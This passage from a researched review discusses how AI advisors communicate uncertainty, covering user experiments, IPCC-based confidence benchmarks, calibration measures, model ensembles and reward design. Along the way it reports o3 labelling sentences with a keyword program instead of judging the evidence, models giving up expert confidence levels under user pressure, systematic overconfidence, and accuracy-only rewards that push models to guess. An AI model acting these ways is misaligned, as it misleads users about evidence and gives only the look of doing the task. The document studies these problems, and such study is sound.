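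People agreed with the AI about as often with the single score (66%) as without it (67%). They were right 62% of the time with the score and 66% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The score did make them slightly less confident in their own answers. Highlighting individual words raised agreement to 73% without improving accuracy. People who saw scores for each step checked less for themselves, clicking on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no scores.

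These scores came from the model itself, and the researchers deliberately did not select good ones because they wanted to reproduce current practice. Models often give high scores to wrong answers. The experiment is therefore a fair test of current displays, but it provides little evidence about the effect of well-calibrated scores.

Even perfect numbers may improve accuracy only a little. Suppose an AI advisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a person working alone is right on 60%. Someone who always follows the AI gets 70%. Now suppose the AI gives its answers a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and 50% on the rest, and that both figures are accurate. The person can follow the AI on the first half and use their own judgement on the second:

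0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

The gain is five percentage points, but it disappears if the person is also right only half the time on the questions the AI finds hard. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which this seems to have happened. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

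In a much larger experiment on first impressions, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one exchange with a chatbot about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a "high" or "low" confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), links to sources, sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing. These additions slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever the format.

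Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, whose answers suggest one reason why the numbers had little effect. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work. A figure such as "85%" is therefore ambiguous unless the advisor explains what it refers to.

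### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Some experts worry that stating uncertainty reduces trust. One IPCC author told Kause and colleagues that uncertainty statements had undermined the findings' credibility with the public and the media. AI developers might likewise fear that users will stop using an advisor that keeps admitting doubt.

The experiments give this objection limited support. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept AI answers, without making them more accurate. But accepting fewer answers is a loss only if the answers are good, and people in the film experiments would have done far better to accept fewer. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the groups, either in confidence in the AI's answers or in general opinions of the system, though with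 48 people per group they could have missed a small effect. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two other studies as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

How uncertainty is worded may matter more than whether it is admitted. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. Wording also mattered in the eight climate communication experiments, with 4,150 people, reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025). When an outcome was described as "unlikely" rather than as having "a small probability", participants thought there was less scientific consensus behind it and judged the description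 less evidence-based, although both phrases admit the same amount of uncertainty. Wording can also affect decisions. *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) reports that positive phrases led to more cautious choices than negative phrases conveying similar probabilities.

Confident errors may be a greater risk to trust. Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they could accept a correct answer marked as low confidence, but one said they would probably stop using AI after a high-confidence error. They were reacting to imagined cases, and the large experiment found no lasting effect of the confidence indicators. However, it showed each person only one exchange, and people usually form their trust in an advisor over many. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which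 the accuracy people observed in an AI affected their acceptance of its answers more than the confidence it stated. If that holds for long-term use, an advisor's record of accuracy will matter more to its users than how it expresses uncertainty.

### Comparing the climate and AI experiments

In both sets of experiments, equivalent statements of uncertainty can produce different reactions, and some confusion remains when uncertainty is given in numbers. The sizes of the effects are not comparable, because the climate studies measure whether readers recover the intended probability, even if it is wrong, while the AI studies with known answers measure whether people get the answer right. The rise from 27% to 40% in correct readings therefore does not predict how much an AI advisor's users would gain from seeing numbers.

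The AI experiments also tested little of how people use forecasts. Neither Villavicencio and colleagues nor Warren and colleagues showed people a range such as 60–75% or asked about a future event. Someone deciding whether to insure a house against flooding needs to use the probability itself rather than agree or disagree with the AI. A closer test would give people an AI advisor's forecasts in words, numbers or both, and ask what probability they took from each one and how much they would pay for insurance. Once the outcomes were known, researchers could compare the readers' Brier scores with the advisor's to measure how much accuracy was lost in communication.

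## Benchmark tests: how well a single AI model states its confidence

Clear wording doesn't help if the AI advisor is more confident than it should be. To test this, researchers ask language models questions with known answers and check the confidence they state. One such test, *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023), uses 8,094 sentences from the three main volumes of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. Each sentence ended with a confidence level in brackets, which the researchers removed and asked models to restore.

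### Restoring the IPCC's confidence levels

The test set has 300 sentences: 50 with low confidence, 100 with medium, 100 with high and 50 with very high. In June 2023, GPT-4 correctly restored 47.0% of the confidence levels after seeing four solved examples, the best result of the three models tested. Three volunteers who were not climate experts got 36.2%. Answering "medium" every time would have scored 33%.

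The researchers also converted the levels to numbers, from 0 for low to 3 for very high, and averaged the answers:

| IPCC's level | GPT-4 | Cohere's Command XL | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 1.06 | 1.82 | 1.46 |
| Medium (1) | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| High (2) | 1.88 | 2.36 | 1.89 |
| Very high (3) | 1.98 | 2.55 | 1.88 |

Lacombe and colleagues stress that all the models were overconfident about low- and medium-confidence statements. On average, Command XL's ratings were about 0.7 of a level too high, and GPT-4's only about 0.1. GPT-4's main fault was rarely using the ends of the scale, so it rated low-confidence statements too high and very-high-confidence statements too low. A user would have seen little difference between its ratings of weakly supported and very well supported findings.

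### Longer reasoning and access to search

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with newer models. Without search, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 48.7%. RoBERTa-Large, a far smaller model that the researchers trained on the other 7,794 sentences, scored 53.7%. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program to label the sentences by looking for certain words, instead of labelling them one by one. The program assigned "high" to sentences containing "very likely", for example, and "medium" to those containing "suggest". It scored 40.7%, so a model can get a fair score without judging any evidence.

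Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can limit its length. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning and 45.0% when it was allowed a small amount. Accuracy fell to about 36% at 768 tokens (words or parts of words) and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21% at 384 tokens.

The researchers conclude that longer reasoning consistently impairs calibration. The accuracy results don't support so strong a claim, because accuracy recovered at the largest reasoning allowances. The early gain was also only ten sentences and may be due to chance. The rise in overconfidence is better evidence, especially since it also appeared when the model rated how sure experts are that various substances cause cancer. But the researchers varied the length of reasoning in only one model.

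Reasoning may be more useful when a model has evidence. *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 612 findings from the same IPCC reports, giving them the paragraphs of evidence preceding each one. Two models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were eight percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting the confidence level the IPCC had assigned.

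Search had a much larger effect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the web, its score rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack information more than reasoning ability. However, the IPCC reports are online with the confidence levels attached, and the paper describes no attempt to keep them out of the search results. The model may have found the sentence and copied its confidence level. Copying would help someone asking about a finding the IPCC has assessed, but not someone asking about a new policy.

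The published ClimateX scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

### What a matching confidence level shows

Even without search, a model may have memorised the reports. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, after the IPCC published the first volume but before the other two. When the IPCC's confidence rose by one level, the model's average answer rose by 0.44 of a level for the first volume and by only 0.19 for the others. Lacombe and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the model had memorised the first volume, though the volumes also cover different subjects, which could explain some of the gap.

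Lu tested for memorisation by giving models the finding and its place in the report but not the evidence. Lu concludes from this test that memory may have contributed to the models' performance but does not fully explain it. The evidence paragraphs may also reveal the answer, because the IPCC authors who summarised the evidence already had a view of how strong it was.

If a model restored all of the IPCC's confidence levels without having seen the reports, that would show only that it agrees with the IPCC, not that its probabilities match outcomes. No later event can show that "medium" was the right level. If a model disagreed with the IPCC and later research proved the model right, its answer would still count as an error.

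The levels are also an imprecise target, since Janzwood found that authors applied the scale inconsistently. Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested how well climate experts would do, so 48.7% could be poor or close to the best anyone could achieve from the sentence alone.

A model's agreement with experts can also drop sharply when a user argues for a wrong answer. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, ran a similar test with 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment and 19 openly available models. Mistral-7B chose the official confidence level for 52.9% of the claims. Its score fell to 4.3% when the researchers added a user message that cited leading climate scientists in support of a wrong level. Adding a description of the evidence to the prompt raised the score only to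 38.1%.

The initial 52.9% was unimpressive, because a model that answered "high" for every claim would have scored 53.9%. The fall is more informative, because an AI advisor's confidence is a poor guide to the evidence if it depends on what the user wants to hear. All the models tested were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may show a smaller fall.

Koneru and colleagues also scored the probabilities that models gave to each level. They used the ranked probability score, which adapts the Brier score to ordered categories:

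RPS = Σ (Pₖ − Oₖ)²

Pₖ is the total probability the model assigns to the first k levels, and Oₖ is 1 if the correct level is among them and 0 if not. The sum leaves out the last level, where both are always 1. If the correct level is "high", a model certain of "medium" scores 1 and one certain of "low" scores 2, so a larger error gets a worse score.

### What AI models mean by "likely"

AI advisors often express uncertainty in words such as "probably", which may stand for different probabilities in the model's usage and the reader's. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024; published in *npj Complexity* in 2026) compared the numbers that people and five language models attach to such words. The models, which included GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE-4, gave numbers that shifted with the wording and language of the question. Summarizing the study in *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI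 as it does*, Kejriwal (2026) writes that the models often fail to match human usage.

A test of newer models found closer agreement between models and people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give each of 11 expressions of probability a number from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. People also disagree widely with one another about that word.

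Models generally gave somewhat higher numbers than people for the same words. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. So if a model calls a side effect "unlikely", a patient may think it is rarer than the model's number implies. But the researchers asked about the words on their own, and a model may use them differently when it answers a real question.

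The researchers also checked whether models use the words consistently. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the same model to turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Mistral-7B was off by 27, worse than the expected error of 25 from always answering 50.

Some error is unavoidable when a model has few words to choose from. If it uses k different values, it minimizes the error by dividing the scale into k equal bands and answering with the middle of each. The average error is then a quarter of a band's width, or 25/k points. GPT-5.5 used 15 values, so its minimum average error was 1.7 points, and the rest of its error came from inconsistency.

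In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belém, Kelly and colleagues asked models what probability another person had in mind when using a phrase expressing uncertainty. According to Petridis and colleagues, models gave the same phrase a higher number when they believed the statement containing it than when they did not. People do this too, but much less. An AI advisor that summarises an expert report could therefore misstate the experts' uncertainty when its own view differs from theirs.

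### Expected calibration error

Agreement about what "likely" means does not show that the things a model calls likely happen often enough. To check that, researchers compare stated confidence with the share of correct answers. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

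ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 95% confidence in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 40% confidence in the other 50, of which 15 are right. The gap is 0.05 in the first bin and 0.10 in the second:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075

A second model also gets 60 answers right but states 60% confidence in all of them. Its ECE is zero, although its stated confidence is as uninformative as the forecast of the forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day. The Brier scores reflect the difference, at 0.16 for the first model and 0.24 for the second.

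The result also depends on the choice of bins, because errors from overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out.

For example, in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned GPT-4o's uncertainty phrases into scores and adjusted the scores to fit its accuracy on school mathematics problems. The adjustment lowered the ECE to 0.005, where 0 is perfect. But before the adjustment, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adjustments of this kind change the scores but do little to improve the ranking of the answers.

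### Checking the words against correct answers

Duan and colleagues also estimated the probability that each phrase corresponded to when GPT-4o used it, by fitting the values that best predicted whether its answers to science questions were right. "Almost certain" had a fitted value of 0.68, compared with 0.92 in surveys of people, and "very likely" had a fitted value of 0.36, compared with 0.85.

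These figures suggest that readers would trust GPT-4o's phrases too much, but some of the figures are unreliable. The fitted value for "likely" was 0, as if every answer with that word had been wrong. The researchers note that values for rare phrases are unstable, which may explain this one. A developer would need many more examples of each phrase before publishing such a table for users.

A single value also hides the range of probabilities that "likely" covers and people's disagreement about it. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats each phrase as a distribution over probabilities. For example, "maybe" might be a curve that peaks at 50% and has about 30% of its area between 40% and 60%. In the ECE calculation, an answer with "maybe" would then count as about 0.3 of an answer in that range, with the rest spread over the other bins. The terms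 in the IPCC's likelihood scale also cover ranges.

The method can also recommend changes in wording, such as replacing 30% of a writer's uses of "likely" with "maybe". Wang and colleagues tried it on 2,662 chest X-ray reports, using later CT scans to check the diagnoses. Radiologists tended to be overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". IPCC authors could not easily get such advice, because few of their statements have known outcomes.

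The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to state their confidence either as a number or as one of 12 phrases. All three were better calibrated with phrases. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.18 with numbers and 0.07 with phrases. On questions about common misconceptions, it was 0.52 with numbers and 0.22 with phrases. GPT-4o got only about a third of those questions right, so an error of 0.52 means the numbers it stated were far too high.

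An AI advisor can still give numbers. GPT-4o defined the 12 phrases, and its definitions worked better than those from a survey of people, but readers would not know the model's definitions and would use their own. A developer could let the model choose a phrase and then print the tested probability beside it, which would keep the better calibration and give readers a number.

Some questions are too ambiguous for a single probability. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) proposes prompts that ask the model for imprecise probabilities instead. Some philosophers also recommend imprecise probabilities for climate ensembles.

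Changing the phrases can correct overconfidence without making a model much better at recognising its mistakes. On the questions about misconceptions, Wang and colleagues reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ECE from 0.25 to 0.04 and its Brier score from 0.30 to 0.21. But the model got 33% of the answers right, so stating 33% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.22, almost as good as the corrected phrases. To do much better, a model has to recognise which of its answers are wrong, and developers try to improve this ability through training.

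## Experiments with groups of AI models: whether their disagreement measures uncertainty

A developer can look for a model's mistakes without further training by collecting several answers to the same question and treating disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Climate scientists use the spread of results in an ensemble in much the same way, and each kind of climate ensemble has a rough AI counterpart.

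| Climate ensemble | AI counterpart | Why the answers differ | What the disagreement leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-condition | One model answers the same question many times | Random word choices | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Perturbed-parameter | One model answers with different prompts, settings or retrieved sources | The wording and the evidence supplied | Faults in the model itself |
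| Multi-model | Models from different developers answer | Differences in training and design | Mistakes that come from shared training data |

The first row is the weakest match. The real atmosphere is chaotic, so the spread of an initial-condition ensemble estimates variability that exists in the world. A language model's random word choices happen only in the software. If someone asks for the chance that a fair coin will land heads, a good model answers 50% every time, although nobody can predict the toss. A developer can also make the answers vary more by raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choices are, without changing the event being predicted.

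Climate models and AI advisors also differ in what they output, which affects all three rows. A climate model's output is a temperature, so the uncertainty appears only in the spread across the ensemble. An AI advisor usually forecasts a probability, which already expresses uncertainty. If five AI models all give a bill a 60% chance of passing, their forecasts have no spread, but each still expresses uncertainty about the outcome.

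### Repeating the question

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeating science and trivia questions exposes a model's errors. They took each model's preferred answer and 15 randomly varied ones, and called an error "self-consistent" if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models grow, repetition may therefore miss a larger share of their remaining errors. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so today's leading models may behave differently.

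The researchers also measured how well disagreement identifies wrong answers. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low values for self-consistent errors are almost true by definition, since these are the errors without disagreement.

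### Changing the prompt

When a developer also varies the wording, some of the total disagreement comes from random variation under a single wording and the rest from differences between wordings. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) separates the two. Suppose a model answers yes 90% of the time to one version of a question and 50% of the time to another. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variances within the two versions are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The versions' average answers, 0.9 and 0.5, each differ from the overall average of 0.7 by 0.2, which adds 0.04. The wording accounts for 19% of the total variance of 0.21. Hawkins and Sutton divided climate uncertainty in a similar way.

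*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) tests whether this kind of disagreement predicts errors in real forecasts. The forecasts came from iPulse AI, the investment research platform Ramdowar works for. Its seven "advisors" were all versions of Google's Gemini with different instructions, such as to take a contrarian view. They made 928 forecasts of price changes over about three months for 232 assets, mostly shares.

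The advisors disagreed most about volatile assets, which are hard for anyone to forecast. Their average error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of forecasts with the least disagreement and 21.1 in the quarter with the most, but predicting no change in price gave similar errors in the same quarters, 9.9 and 21.2 points. Selecting the quarter of assets with the steadiest past prices gave a lower error, 8.0 points, than selecting the quarter with the least disagreement, although this advantage came almost entirely from one of the four batches of forecasts.

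Agreement about whether a price would rise or fall was no more useful. When at least six advisors agreed on the direction, their average forecast was in the right direction 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. But when Ramdowar used the most common direction instead of the average forecast, the groups with less agreement were right 54% of the time.

People could still use the disagreement to estimate how far off a forecast might be, as they do with ensemble spread. But the disagreement did not show when the advisors' forecasts contained information beyond the price history. The test could not easily have detected this, because the average forecast was typically only about three points from zero, so its error had to be close to that of predicting no change.

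### Models from different developers

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the stated probability minus the outcome. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.77, which hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably memorised. Spiro cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

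The formula for the effective number of climate models applies here too:

3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

The three models therefore count as about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1/0.77, or about 1.3. (Spiro gives 1.3 for the three models, but that is the limit for any number of models.) At a correlation of 0.2, three people would count as 2.1 independent forecasters, and a very large crowd would count as five.

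The AI models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026. The comparison with people also needs care, because the figures for people come from earlier work by Mannes and co-authors, not from these 568 questions. The method itself raises the correlations, because every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose two people who know nothing independently choose random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for events that happen half the time. The outcome adds a variance of 0.25 to both people's errors, and each person's guess adds 0.04. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though their guesses are unrelated. The effective number still correctly shows how little averaging their guesses would help, but a correlation of 0.77 doesn't by itself prove that AI models share faults.

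Spiro's other results are better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. As in a climate ensemble, a shared bias doesn't increase the models' disagreement. According to *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025), comparing an ensemble's spread with its error works only if the average bias is small.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports tests of somewhat newer models, four Claude models and two older Qwen models, on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models did not have search. The study correlated their squared errors, which don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low, so its figures are not directly comparable with Spiro's. The average correlation was 0.42 for questions settled by the end of 2024 and 0.62 for those settled from the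 end of June 2025. Most of the increase was among the Claude models. The correlation may have risen because the models remembered different past outcomes, which made their errors differ, but gave similar cautious answers about newer events. However, the training data of three of the Claude models ran past June 2025, so some of the later questions may not have been new to them.

Economists know of a similar effect. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains that when forecasters all rely on old information, their forecasts move towards the same long-run average, so they disagree less even though the future has become harder to predict. AI models without search could likewise agree most closely when they have the least information.

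Models also share mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a group of only the best models would probably share more mistakes.

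*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This may be partly because some wrong options mislead people as well as models. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper takes as a sign that the group collectively "knows" the answer. But if the questions had four options, 15 random guessers would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

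Correlations can also be much lower. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models that judged the work of other AI systems and found an average error correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The more accurate judges had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The effective number of independent models therefore depends on the task and the models, and developers need to measure it for their own AI advisor.

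### Choosing the members of a group

The most accurate models don't always make the best group. Suppose models A and B each have a Brier score of 0.20 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Model C is worse, with a score of 0.24, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with A's. If none of the models is biased, the average forecasts score

A and B: (0.20 + 0.20 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.20)/4 = 0.19

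A and C: (0.20 + 0.24 + 2 × 0.3 × √(0.20 × 0.24))/4 ≈ 0.14

The less accurate model improves the group far more.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found a case of this with newer models. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and looked for the best combination of five forecasts drawn from a pool of five models. The best combination had two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On their scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best combination without Grok 4 scored 1.7 points lower. Excluding just GPT-5 or just Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model by itself, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other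 leading models.

These differences are small, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. They also chose and scored the combinations on the same questions, which favours the winner. Their rules allowed at most three forecasts from one model, so the best combination had to be a mixture. Mixing also did better in a separate test without that limit. Combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points, and adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7.

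Aitchison and colleagues explain the benefit with a standard identity for the squared error of an average forecast:

error of the average = average error of the members − variance of their forecasts

If two models give an event probabilities of 90% and 50% and it happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The squared error of their average forecast is 0.09, which is 0.13 minus the variance of the forecasts, 0.04. If both models had given 70%, the average forecast would have had the same error without any disagreement. Wider disagreement reduces the group's error only if it raises the members' average error by less than it raises the variance.

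*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) distinguishes how independent models' errors are from how widely their forecasts vary, and measures the first. Douven used a statistical method to set weights for 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, based on 160 past questions. Models with more independent errors tended to receive larger weights (a rank correlation of 0.48), whereas accuracy was almost unrelated to weight (−0.08). With only 15 models, the 0.48 correlation could be due to chance.

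On 94 later questions, the simple average of the models had a Brier score of 0.313, and the weighted forecast scored 0.241. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the weighted forecast was only slightly better than that and the simple average was worse. The weighting may have helped mainly by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

Information theory gives a more general rule for choosing members. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that if errors are independent, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models. If errors are correlated, they suggest starting with the most accurate model and repeatedly adding the one with the largest

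I(Y; Xⱼ | X_S)

Y is the right answer, Xⱼ is the candidate model's answer and X_S is the set of answers already collected. The expression measures how much the candidate's answer would reduce uncertainty about the right answer. A model that always repeats an existing member scores zero, however accurate it is.

They also calculate the lowest error rate that any number of equally accurate models can reach:

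lowest error rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

Here ε is each model's error rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. ρ is the correlation between hidden variables that the researchers assume underlie the errors, so it isn't comparable with Spiro's figure. On medical questions, they estimated ρ at 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, a group of unlimited size is still wrong on 17% of questions when ρ is 0.75, and on 10% when it is 0.45.

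The gains in their medical test were smaller. Five models chosen by their rule were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model was wrong about 17% of the time, so adding the next four most accurate did not reduce errors. A method that avoided overlapping answers but gave too little weight to accuracy brought in weak models, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

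Independent errors also can't make up for poor accuracy in forecasting. *TimeSeek* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the errors of AI models and those of prediction markets, which suggests that combining their forecasts should help. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a forecast that gave equal weight to the market price and the average of four models scored 0.189, which was better than the models' 0.219 but worse than the market's 0.176.

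The average of the four models was about as good as the best of them, which scored 0.217. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest to predict the success of new ventures, in which a group of 20 models did worse than the best single model. But users rarely know in advance which model will be best, so a group that comes close to it can still be useful.

### How much agreement and disagreement tell a user

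If AI models share many errors, their agreement may mean little. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give a formula for independent advisors. If each of K advisors is right with probability p on a yes-or-no question, a unanimous answer is right with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴷ)

If five advisors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 98.6% of the time. But suppose that on half of the questions all five repeat the same source, which is also right 70% of the time. The error correlation is then 0.5, and a unanimous answer is right only 74% of the time. In this case, the majority is right 81% of the time when the advisors disagree, so a user would be wrong to trust unanimous answers most.

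Disagreement can also look more worrying than it is. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisors are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost certain to be right.

The shared-source example assumes that models copy one another equally often on easy and hard questions. In experiments with factual questions, disagreement usually does help identify wrong answers. A question such as "Who designed this bridge?" has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that answer incorrectly often give different names. Tan and colleagues looked at questions where one model repeated the same mistake, and found that a larger model from another developer consistently made that mistake too on only 9.6% of them. Multiple-choice tests offer fewer wrong answers, which may be one reason Kim and colleagues found so much agreement.

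*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models. The mixed group was better on average at identifying wrong answers in all ten main tasks. In a separate test of factual questions, adding other models' answers raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even when a model's own answers were most consistent, the other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. The method works less well for tasks such as summarising, where many answers are acceptable. The researchers also warn that it will underestimate uncertainty if the models share training data.

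Another method takes less computation because it needs only one answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) gave the first model's answer to a second model and calculated how improbable the words were under the second model. On a test of general knowledge, this gave an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The study used only small models, and in some trivia tests the first model's own uncertainty predicted correctness better.

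For questions of fact, then, disagreement is a useful warning of error, but agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy. There is less evidence about forecasts, and they need a stricter test because the average probability already predicts the size of the error. Even well-calibrated forecasts have worse Brier scores near 50% than near 90%, whether or not the models agree. A developer should therefore compare questions with the same average but different amounts of disagreement. For example, five models might all give 70% on some questions, while on others their forecasts range from 45% to 95% and average 70%. If 70% of the events happen in both groups, disagreement provides no information beyond the average. If only 60% happen in the second group, the AI advisor should report 60% when its models average 70% but disagree that much.

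## Training experiments: rewarding AI models for accurate probabilities

Comparing several answers doesn't change the models, but developers can also train a model to state more accurate probabilities, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. What the model learns about uncertainty depends on how the program scores the answers.

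### Why a reward for right answers teaches guessing

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, whereas "I don't know" earns nothing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests counting only right answers encourage guessing in the same way. If the model also states its confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward, so the model isn't penalized for claiming 99%.

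This reward also makes a model's answers more uniform. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B 30%. If a model chooses A with probability x, its average reward is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), or 0.3 + 0.4x, which is highest when it always chooses A. *SanSi* (2026) explains that such a reward trains the answer and not the probability. A user who then repeats the question twenty times may get the same answer every time, although the evidence is still split 70 to 30.

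Taking points off for wrong answers discourages a model from guessing when it is unsure. In one scheme from Kalai and colleagues, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold the developer chooses. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The model learns when to answer, but a user still doesn't know whether an answer has an 80% or a 99% chance of being right.

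### Why a Brier penalty rewards honesty

A developer can instead subtract the Brier score from the reward as a penalty. If the model states a confidence q in an answer whose true probability of being right is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a model's expected penalty is smallest when it states the true probability. If the true probability is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 when the model states 70% and 0.30 when it states 100%.

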